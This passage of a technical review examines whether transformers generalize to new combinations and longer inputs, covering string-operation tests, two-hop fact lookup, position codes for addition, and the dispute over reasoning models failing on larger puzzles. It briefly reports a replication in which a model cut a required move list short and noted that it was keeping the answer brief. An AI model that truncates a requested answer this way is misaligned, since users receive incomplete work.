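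Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed how many times "thrice" repeats a disc. The operations in training had always produced between two and eight discs. The model could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, which might be a length problem, but it also could not learn to output a disc just once. When they trained a new model without any operations that produced four discs, it could not reliably repeat a disc four times, although four is in the middle of the trained range.

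Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks without strong built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, that the training method they tested did not make one kind of network systematic. It is also unclear how well people would do on their new phrases. Lake and Baroni tested people on only a handful of phrases, and Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect, but have not shown, that people would do better than the model on the new ones.

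### Two operations on strings of letters

The networks in those studies had to give their answers directly. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether writing out intermediate steps makes recombination possible. They trained transformers from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Operation F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. F1 turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 then turns NCCY into CCYN. The training text contained the string, the names of the two operations, the intermediate string and the answer.

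| What changed | Training | Test | Chains entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same pairs of operations as in the test | Same pairs as in training | 100% |
| Combination | Three of the four possible pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01% |
| One operation | F1 then F1 | F1 then F2 | 0% |
| Both operations | F1 then F1 | F2 then F2 | 0% |
| Letters | Some letters and orders | New orders or unseen letters | 0% |
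| Length of string | 4 letters | 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters | 0% |

The two rows with a new operation are not very informative. If F2 never appeared in training, neither a network nor a person could have learned what it does. The new combination is a fairer test because the network was trained on both operations in both positions.

When the test was F2 followed by F2, the network wrote the correct intermediate string every time and then almost always gave a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it was reproducing the most similar solution from training. For example, a network trained only on F1 followed by F2 was given HUSP and told to apply F1 twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2, moving the first letter to the end, and answered HFCU instead of HUSP. The 0.01% of answers that were correct were accidents, on strings like ANAN for which F1 and F2 give the same result. Only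 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

A network was trained to apply operation F1 and then F2, and was tested on the reverse order. It got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the network could keep applying F1 first, as in training, and still answer correctly. A test that checked only the final answers would have recorded perfect generalization.

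But this task is very small for testing whether a network learns a general rule. Two operations make only four pairs, so the task has the same limitation as the four-sentence language that Goodale and Mascarenhas describe. A network trained on three of the pairs can memorize a separate procedure for each, and nothing in its training favors the rule "apply whichever operation comes next" over memorization. Adding a tiny share of examples of the missing pair, about 0.015%, was enough for the network to learn it quickly. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. The quick learning would also be consistent with a network that had already learned the operations and lacked only the connection between them.

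The length test has a similar weakness. The network was asked to apply F1 and then F2 to the five-letter string IGLLQ. The correct steps were VTYYD and TYYDV, but it wrote TYY and then TYYV, so its final answer had only four letters. Every training string had four letters, so the rules "write four letters" and "write as many letters as there are in the input" fit the data equally well. The way transformers represent positions may also contribute to errors on longer strings. Mixing the effective lengths in the training text improved the results.

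### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in networks with 62,000 to 3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter task. Both scored 100% in-distribution, but on a new combination LLaMA got 8.52% right and Qwen 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations, they solved none with one operation and at most 0.26% with three. Problems with one operation are easier than those with two, so the models had evidently learned a fixed format rather than a procedure they could stop early.

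The failures are therefore unlikely to be due to the models being too small, but they may not show how large models reason in ordinary use. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples in one rigid format, which could have suppressed a more flexible ability that the model had before. A more direct test would define the two operations in the prompt of a model without this fine-tuning and ask for all four combinations, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one.

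They support their general claim with a theorem. If B is the largest possible error on a question and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, then, apart from a term for sampling noise,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ.

Δ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no questions in common. A new combination never occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the theorem's upper bound on the error is at least 2B. No error can exceed B, so the bound holds even for a system that makes no mistakes. The theorem is therefore consistent with the models failing but does not imply that they will.

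### Two facts in one forward pass

Some questions require a model to combine two facts without writing any intermediate steps. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", it has to get from Barack to Michelle and from Michelle to 1964. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such questions about an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. Training included every individual fact and many two-step combinations, but 5% of the facts appeared in none of those combinations.

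After 14,000 steps, the network had fitted its training data, but its accuracy on new combinations of facts had never exceeded 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on new combinations of facts it had seen in other combinations, an example of grokking. For facts it had seen only individually, its accuracy on combinations was still zero after two million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations at one point in the network with those from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and arrived at Michelle, and the upper layers then looked up Michelle's year of birth. The network therefore has to store a fact twice, in the lower layers for use in the first step and in the upper layers for use in the second. Training does not push the network to make the upper-layer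 copy of a fact that is never used in the second step. Even with facts it had seen only on their own, the network reached the intermediate entity but failed at the second lookup.

The same kind of network succeeded on another task that requires two facts, comparing two entities on an attribute such as age. It generalized even to entities whose values had appeared in training only as single facts. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. Wang and colleagues also found that sharing weights between layers, which gives the upper layers access to the same stored facts, improved generalization on the chained questions.

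This explanation does not fit easily with a simple contrast between algorithms and pattern matching. The network carries out two lookups in order, even for pairs of facts it has never seen together, but fails when a fact is missing from the layers where it must be looked up. Wang and colleagues connect their finding to the claim in *Faith and Fate* that transformers match pieces of familiar solutions, but a network that works out "Michelle" as an intermediate step is doing more than that.

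Accuracy alone does not show whether a network uses this mechanism. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network can generalize after long training without using this kind of circuit, and that the circuit can form without grokking. It also finds that networks follow the same reasoning path on in-distribution questions before and after grokking, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' view that the network mostly memorizes at first.

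In a further experiment by Wang and colleagues, a transformer solved a task that seemed to require search without needing to search. They withheld some entities' values, such as their ages, and gave only comparisons with other entities. To compare two of these entities, a solver would have to search thousands of facts for two others that link them. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in the prompt, got at most 37.3% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The grokked transformer got 99.3% because it had inferred most of the missing values during training and could look them up and compare them as before.

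### Learning to compose through reinforcement learning

If a model writes "Michelle" before it continues, the second lookup starts in the lowest layer, so the missing copy should no longer matter. Whether the model then composes its skills depends on whether it has learned to use its own written steps this way.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows. They wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately by having it solve problems with the definitions in the prompt, then training it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. They then split the functions into two sets and used only one for reinforcement learning, in which the model solved problems like func_2(func_16(x)) and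 received a reward if its final answer was correct. The test problems used functions from the other set, which the model had learned individually but had not practiced combining.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | close to 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
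| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The two-function column is the clean test of recombination because its problems are no deeper than those in training. Three functions add length, and accuracy with four was about 15%. If the model's only remaining errors were independent and equally likely at each function, 64% accuracy on two functions would imply 80% per function and 51% on three. The observed 27% is much lower, so either the error rate per function rises or the model still has trouble composing functions. Yuan and colleagues found that 55% of the failures remaining after training were mistakes about what a single function does, and that errors in handling the composition had become much rarer.

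The ability also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After learning to compose string functions, a model that already had the basic Countdown skills solved 35% of problems at the third level of difficulty, though it had not practiced any composed Countdown problems.

Critics of such results argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find given many attempts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, tested this claim on a transformer for which they knew all the pretraining data. It had learned to rewrite strings of symbols one simple rule at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

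Knowing the parts is not always enough for reinforcement learning to teach a model to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned two kinds of calculation and then received reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. This training helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. The paper notes a tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model needed no such examples. One possible reason is that their model could already solve a few composed problems, including about 5% of those with three functions, and reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward.

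Training on combined skills seems to help models combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared models trained on single skills with models trained on combinations of skills. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. Training on single skills did not reliably improve performance on combinations, but training on combinations improved it greatly and usually preserved or improved the single skills.

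Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% of new combinations right, while Yuan and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model of the same size, got 64%. The tasks differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to attribute the low score to the architecture. Yuan and colleagues' model learned from many combinations and had to find its own solutions, while Zhao and colleagues' model copied a fixed format and saw very few combinations.

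### Failures without extra length

Park and colleagues separated structure from length by drawing the solutions to Countdown problems as trees. A model trained with reinforcement learning generalized to problems with more numbers and to unseen tree shapes. But among solutions of the same depth, it remained weaker on those whose trees lean to the right. For example, 20 − 2 × (3 + 5) and (3 + 5) × 2 + 20 both need three operations, one after another. In the first, a model that writes from left to right has to write the 20 before it has calculated what to subtract, which may be why such solutions are harder. This difference would not be visible if accuracy were measured only by length.

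When a model has mastered the parts and the new problem needs no more steps than the old ones, a failure cannot come from more chances for error or from too few layers for extra steps. Something in the network must tie a skill or a fact to the settings where it appeared in training. Such a failure is stronger evidence against a general procedure than a failure on longer problems. The adder with room for 20 columns fails every 40-digit sum, but it would pass any test that arranges familiar digits in new ways within those columns. A network that fails such a test has not learned column addition even for short numbers, though it may still be calculating, as Wang and colleagues' network does when it finds Michelle but cannot retrieve 1964.

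## When do transformers handle inputs longer than those they were trained on?

When a network trained to add 20-digit numbers is given 40-digit numbers, the sum takes more steps, and the input also changes in other ways. Some tokens are at positions that never occurred in training, attention is divided among more tokens, and the digits to be added together are farther apart. Any of these changes could make the network fail even if it has learned to carry correctly. Researchers have tested their effects by changing how a problem is written or how a network encodes positions, while keeping the task the same.

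### Finding the right digit

A transformer processes its input tokens in parallel, so most designs add a position code, a set of numbers that indicates where each token is. The simplest kind uses a separate code for every position, which is adjusted during training. If no training text reaches position 60, that position's code keeps its random starting values. Henry and colleagues describe such codes as undefined beyond the training length. Most current language models use rotary codes (RoPE), which represent the distance between two tokens as an angle of rotation, but training still covers only the distances between tokens in the training texts.

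An attention layer scores every earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the tokens' information. If the right token scores 5 points more than the others, which are all tied, its weight among n tokens is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1). That is 89% for 20 tokens, 43% for 200 and 7% for 2,000. The same scores that pick out one digit in a short sum therefore mix many digits together in a long one. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that the weights differ from an exact selection by at most 2ne^(−β), where β is the gap in scores. This bound grows with n unless β grows too.

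To add two numbers, a network also has to find the two digits in each column. The table shows 352 + 416 = 768 with every number reversed, so the units come first.

| Token | 2 | 5 | 3 | + | 6 | 1 | 4 | = | 8 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Place in the number | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |

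The two units digits, 2 and 6, are four positions apart. For two n-digit numbers the distance is n + 1, so a network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits never has to match digits more than 21 positions apart. Adding two 40-digit numbers requires matching digits 41 positions apart.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found that networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits often got 11-digit sums wrong by adding a neighboring digit instead of the correct one. The networks made mistakes about as often with a carry as without one, so carrying was not the main difficulty. Bie and colleagues found the same kind of digit misalignment in commercial models.

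Untrained position codes cannot be the only cause. Starting each training example at a random position trains every code, but Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) report in *Position Coupling* that networks trained this way still generalized poorly on addition. Nevermann and Gros (2026) isolate the effect of distance in *Distance generalization in transformers*. Their networks always received 256 tokens and had to copy ten random tokens after a delay. Training used delays of 15 to 25. Accuracy was high for those delays but fell for others, even though no position was new. Nevermann and Gros scored each token with the correct earlier tokens in place, so mistakes could not build up. Copying also involves no long chain of reasoning, so the failures had to come from finding the right tokens. Networks with no position code generalized best, and those with rotary codes did worst. A network without a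 code can still infer some order because each token has access only to the tokens before it.

### What a transformer can easily represent

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which tasks a network would generalize on. They wrote solutions in RASP-L, a small programming language that imitates a transformer. A program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. It has no loops or branches, because a network has a fixed number of layers, and each line needs at most one layer. A line can either apply a function to every element separately or imitate attention. In attention, each position selects the earlier positions that meet a condition, such as holding the same symbol, and takes the average, minimum or maximum of their values. Programs can compare two positions or move one step forward or back. They cannot do other arithmetic with positions,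 such as finding the middle of the input, because a network might need different position codes for that at every length.

The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs.

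Counting meets both conditions. Given 2 and 5, the network has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A program for this finds the two numbers in the question and the last number in the answer so far. It writes the first number if the answer is empty, stops if the last number equals the second one in the question, and otherwise writes the last number plus one. The rule is the same for four numbers or a hundred. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, it did not generalize at all. Zhao and colleagues' letter task had the same flaw, because every training string had four letters.

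Copying suggests that the difficulty of the steps matters little. A person would use the same procedure whether or not symbols repeat, but repetition can stop a transformer from handling longer sequences. If no symbol repeats, the network can find its last written symbol in the original sequence and copy the one after it. Networks trained on such sequences of up to 40 symbols copied 50 symbols perfectly. If the sequence consists of only two symbols, as in "abaab", this method doesn't work because the same symbol can have different symbols after it. The network then has to keep track of exact positions, and it failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

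Zhou and colleagues could not find a short program for ordinary addition. In 381 + 619 = 1000, a carry starts in the units and passes through every column, but a model that writes from left to right has to produce the leading 1 first. The model also has to do arithmetic on positions to match the digits. Networks trained on ordinary sums did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than their training inputs.

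Adding index hints, which are letters that label the columns, and reversing the answer so that the units come first removes these obstacles. With both changes, 47 + 36 = 83 becomes a4b7 + a3b6 = b3a8. After writing b, the network can find the earlier b's and read the digits that follow them, 7 and 6, by the same method that copies non-repeating sequences. They add up to 13, so it writes 3. It can then work out the carry for the next column from the text, because a column produces a carry exactly when the digit written for it is smaller than the sum of its two digits. Here 3 is smaller than 13, so the network carries 1.

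With both hints and a reversed answer, most networks trained on numbers of slightly more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the entire sum. With hints but the answer in its usual order, networks generalized on random sums but failed on sums with long carries until Zhou and colleagues included many long carries in the training data.

A scratchpad helps for similar reasons, by turning a loop into single steps. For parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, networks generalized from 40 symbols to 50 when they wrote down the running result after each 1. But a scratchpad lowered accuracy at finding the most common symbol in a sequence, because filling in the scratchpad took a more complicated program than answering directly.

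The conjecture does not predict how far a network will generalize. There is also no practical way to find the shortest program for a task, so the lack of a known program may only mean that nobody has thought of one.

### C-RASP and learning in the limit

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) address this weakness in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* by using C-RASP, a precisely defined programming language. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and it can add, subtract and compare such counts. For example, a program can test whether brackets are balanced by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. Programs can use position only by referring to nearby tokens, such as the previous one, or to a repeating pattern, such as every second token.

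Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner receives the correct outputs for all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It then picks a transformer that is close to the simplest one that reproduces them all, with simplicity measured partly by the number of layers and the size of the weights. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for large enough n every transformer chosen this way is also correct on inputs of up to n tokens, twice the training length. The proof works because the preference for simplicity leaves only a finite number of procedures. Each wrong procedure gives a wrong output at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to reveal an error in every wrong procedure, only correct ones remain.

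This kind of guarantee is called learning in the limit. It does not specify how long the training inputs must be, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute the required length for C-RASP programs in general. The guarantee also assumes that attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length to counteract the blurring of attention in long inputs, a correction that ordinary transformers lack.

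Huang and colleagues also prove that C-RASP cannot express adding n-digit numbers or copying arbitrary strings. In the class of networks they study, everything a network uses from the first half of an input to process the second half fits into a message whose length grows only logarithmically with input length, but copying an arbitrary string requires the whole first half. A family of networks that solves these tasks at ever greater lengths must therefore keep growing, for example in layers or numerical precision. This does not rule out that a particular network trained on 20-digit numbers succeeds on 40-digit ones.

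Experiments supported the theory. Huang and colleagues studied 17 simple formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. They then trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages and failed on the other four. One of those four consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e must be b. A person would find that rule trivial, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether a transformer will generalize on it. C-RASP predicts the failures on this rule and on ordinary addition without assuming that networks memorize solutions.

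### Position codes that mark place

Index hints double the length of the text. Cho and colleagues achieved the same effect without the added text by changing the position codes so that digits in the same place share a code, as in the bottom row of the table above. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar scheme, Abacus embeddings, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. Both schemes start the numbering at a random value in each training step or example, so the model trains on codes for the 90th digit even though no training number is that long.

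Zhou, Alon and colleagues kept the hints and combined them with FIRE, a position code that expresses the distance between two tokens relative to the length of the text so far. All the methods in the table write the answer with the units digit first.

| Source | Method | Longest numbers in training | Longer test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Index hints | just over 40 digits | 50 digits | 100% in most runs |
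| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | Index hints and FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% in the best of ten runs |
| Cho and colleagues | Shared codes for each place | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% in the median run |
| McLeish and colleagues | Shared codes for each place | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99% |

McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that their networks cannot go beyond the codes that occurred in training. With starting values of up to 100 and numbers of up to 20 digits, the codes end at about 120, which is also the greatest length they report solving. This limit is like that of the adder with room for 20 columns. Larger starting values would raise the networks' limit without changing the procedure for adding.

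Random sums are a fairly weak test, though, because a rule that uses only the three columns to the right of each digit would get about 95% of random 100-digit sums right, and one that uses four columns would get about 99.5%. Zhou and colleagues' test with long carries excludes such rules, but only up to 50 digits. The other networks also write the units first, which makes the true carry as easy to compute as an estimate of it, so there is little reason to think they use a local rule.

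Longer inputs can need more layers of computation, which better position codes do not provide. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Binary addition suits this design because each pass can add every column without carrying, then move the carries one column to the left for the next pass. For 011 + 001 (3 + 1), the first pass gives 010 with a carry of 010, the second gives 000 with a carry of 100, and the third gives 100, which is 4. During training, the network receives the number of passes for each example but not the intermediate results. McLeish and colleagues found that looping also helps networks that use place codes. Looping and feeding the input in again at every layer together raised accuracy on sums longer than those in training from 92.9%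 to 99.1%.

### The same training with different results

Some of Zhou, Alon and colleagues' runs did much worse than their best one. They trained ten networks on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. All ten fitted the training data and were perfect within the trained range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. McLeish and colleagues describe it as ranging from near-perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits. Changing only the order of the training data had a similar effect. Using larger networks did not reduce the variation, and one with 268 million weights did worse at 100 digits than one with 5 million.

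A single failed run is therefore weak evidence about what an architecture can learn from a given set of data. The spread also shows that networks with perfect accuracy inside the trained range can behave very differently outside it. A length test can distinguish between these ten networks, but its result applies only to the network tested, not to transformers or to the training method.

Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the FIRE networks' wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit. The mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the columns. A network that follows the procedure but makes occasional errors would fail in this way. Networks with other position codes instead stopped before the sum was finished.

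How far the networks extrapolated depended heavily on the length of their training problems. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer numbers. Those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. The short factors in Dziri and colleagues' training data may also have contributed to GPT-3's failure on longer multiplication.

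### Extending the range without place codes

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a standard six-layer transformer without positional encodings on correct sums of numbers of up to 16 digits, with the digits reversed. They then had it answer 50,000 sums with 17-digit numbers and added its uncorrected answers to the training data. They repeated this with 18-digit numbers, and so on. The network eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The same method extended copying from 10 symbols to more than 120.

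By the end, the network had trained on long problems, so this isn't length generalization in the strict sense. But nobody gave it correct answers to sums of more than 16 digits. At each stage, it must have generalized by one digit well enough for the next stage to work. Someone who only saw the first network fail on 100 digits would have missed this ability. The method is less reliable on harder tasks. In multiplication and maze solving, mistakes accumulated across stages unless Lee and colleagues filtered the answers, for example by discarding those that were too short or by taking a majority vote among several networks.

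A network can also learn to handle longer inputs from a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers jointly on sums of up to 16 digits and related problems of up to 32 digits. In one experiment, the related problems were to add each column without carrying and to mark where carries occur. Networks trained only on the sums failed beyond 16 digits, while the best of the jointly trained ones came close to 32. When the longer task was merely to copy the first number, performance on the sums did not improve. This suggests that the network needed practice at something like the matching of digits that addition requires, not just exposure to longer inputs.

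The results again varied with the starting weights, and transfer does not always help. Nevermann and Gros trained networks on two copying tasks with different delays, and in those with rotary position encodings, training on one task mostly worsened generalization on the other. By contrast, Cai and colleagues found that the longer SmolLM-360M, a small language model, had been pretrained on ordinary text and code, the better it generalized to longer sums after fine-tuning, even though it could hardly add in this format beforehand. Results from small networks trained from scratch may therefore underestimate how well larger models generalize.

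### Keeping each piece short

Another approach is to divide a long problem into pieces about as long as the training problems. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes an inductive scratchpad, in which the network works out each new state from the question and the previous state. With one format, networks trained on 10-digit addition generalized to 18 digits. With another, they generalized from 4 digits to 26.

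External memory can extend length generalization further. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba, a state-space model, to add numbers of up to 5 digits by moving a pointer through a stored text and reading a little at a time. It then added 1,000-digit numbers. Because Mamba isn't a transformer, this result isn't direct evidence about transformers, but it shows that a model can learn a general procedure from very short examples if each step needs only a small amount of nearby information.

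Brösamle and Eckstein applied the idea to transformers that solve Sudoku puzzles. They trained networks to imitate a program that fills in a cell, continues until it reaches a contradiction and then backtracks. In the segmented version, the network writes 512 tokens of working and then a summary of the current state. The next segment starts from the summary alone. A 12-layer network trained on solutions of at most 4,096 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which takes between one and nine million tokens. It therefore made fewer than one fatal error per ten million tokens.

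Networks that wrote the same steps in one continuous text failed on solutions much longer than those in training. A six-layer network trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly even on solutions well short of that limit, although six layers were enough to learn the segmented version. Adding two layers fixed this, while more precise arithmetic made almost no difference, so the smaller network evidently failed because it lacked capacity.

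### Does the format supply the algorithm?

McLeish and colleagues' networks with and without place codes can have the same layers and train on the same sums. If only the network with place codes succeeds on 100-digit sums, the other's failure can't show that transformers are unable to learn addition, or that the failing network had only matched patterns. Place codes contain no information about adding digits or carrying, so the failing network probably lacked a way to locate the right digits. It may also have learned a different procedure, since better alignment could change what a network learns in training. Finding out would require examining the inside of both networks.

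Critics can reply that these formats supply part of the algorithm by hand. The first step of column addition is lining up the columns, and a place code does this for the network. Reversed answers fix the order of the steps, and Fan and colleagues' looped networks receive the number of repetitions. Cho and colleagues describe their method as injecting the known structure of the task. A network that depends on such help has not learned the whole procedure from examples, and nobody can design the help for a task whose procedure is unknown.

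This is a fair objection to the claim that the networks discovered addition, but it does not justify concluding from a network's failure that it was pattern matching. If a network can add 100-digit numbers once someone lines up the columns, its earlier failure was mainly a failure to line them up. Teachers give children the same help by showing them how to write numbers in columns, and most adults would struggle to add two 40-digit numbers printed end to end.

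The objection is also weaker against self-improvement and transfer, which need no code designed for the task. Lee and colleagues still reversed the digits for addition, but their copying task used no special format. They supplied a schedule of gradually longer problems. In both versions of the Sudoku experiments, the training text contained the entire algorithm, so neither network had to discover it. Their results differed because each had to handle a different amount of text at once.

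## Do reasoning models collapse on larger puzzles?

Most of the networks discussed so far trained on a single task, often in a format designed for it. Commercial reasoning models learn from a much wider range of material and can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, which should be enough to work through a puzzle with a few hundred moves. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that such models nevertheless fail almost completely once a puzzle exceeds a certain size. They concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize. Their paper started an unusually public dispute, much of it about whether the test itself had caused the failures.

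### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never place a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

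Checker Jumping starts with red checkers on the left of a row, blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. The two colors must swap sides by sliding forward into the space or jumping over one checker of the other color. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacked blocks and can move only the top block of a stack.

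| Puzzle | Size n | Fewest moves | Where accuracy was near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each color | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs, for most models |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks |

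Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that do not write long chains of thought, at equal token budgets. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized ones, and both kinds failed on large ones. Chains of thought grew longer with puzzle size at first, but began to shorten near the point of collapse, although most models were still far below their token limit. This shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

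Claude's chains of thought contain some evidence of search. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually wrote down several wrong solutions before it reached a correct one. Reciting a stored solution would not explain these wrong attempts, although the prompt did ask for a full list of moves for every solution considered. On small puzzles it often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, and on the largest puzzles it never found a correct one.

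### Did the answers run out of room?

A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates ten tokens per move, which makes the answer about 328,000 tokens long, five times the limit. By the same estimate, 12 disks need 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit, but 13 need 82,000. Failure on 13 or more disks under these conditions is therefore not evidence about a model's reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

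Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. The list of moves for 8 disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the token limit does not explain those failures. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, conclude that the models ran out of tokens, but they place the collapse at around 13 disks.

Models may also stop before they have to. Lawsen cites a replication in which a model cut its list of moves short, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. This could explain the shrinking chains of thought too, since a model that won't write out the whole solution has less to work out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes much too early for this explanation. With 8 disks it came at around move 40 of 255, and with 10 disks usually within the first 100 of 1,023. A list that stops early should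 be correct up to where it stops, so unless their program counted the stopping point as an error, the models were making illegal moves and not just abbreviating.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks on. When two copies of the model took turns, problems began at 4 disks, and the copies often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

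These results make output length an unlikely cause of the failures on 8 disks. However, asking for a few moves at a time adds another difficulty, because a model that sees only the current position has to work out again at every request which part of the stack it is moving and where that part is going. Someone carrying out the recursive procedure remembers this.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to give a precise rate. A correct program works for any number of disks, so a model that writes one has more than memorized move lists. But the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have memorized the program. They may also be unable to follow the procedure they can write down, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described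 the carry method without having used it.

### What became of Lawsen's comment

Many readers took Lawsen's comment for a serious rebuttal. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's explanation that it was meant as obvious satire, but that a researcher who reviews conference papers had found it no worse than many serious submissions. Shin (2025), who had presented the comment to a journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers, published a correction that November.

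The comment credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its first version assumed that a model would rewrite the full list of moves at every step, which put the token limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to where the models failed. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, well above where they failed. The comment is weak as research, and its test of programs was too small to settle anything. But its arithmetic about 15 disks is right, and so is its most damaging point, about the river crossings.

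### Crossings with no solution

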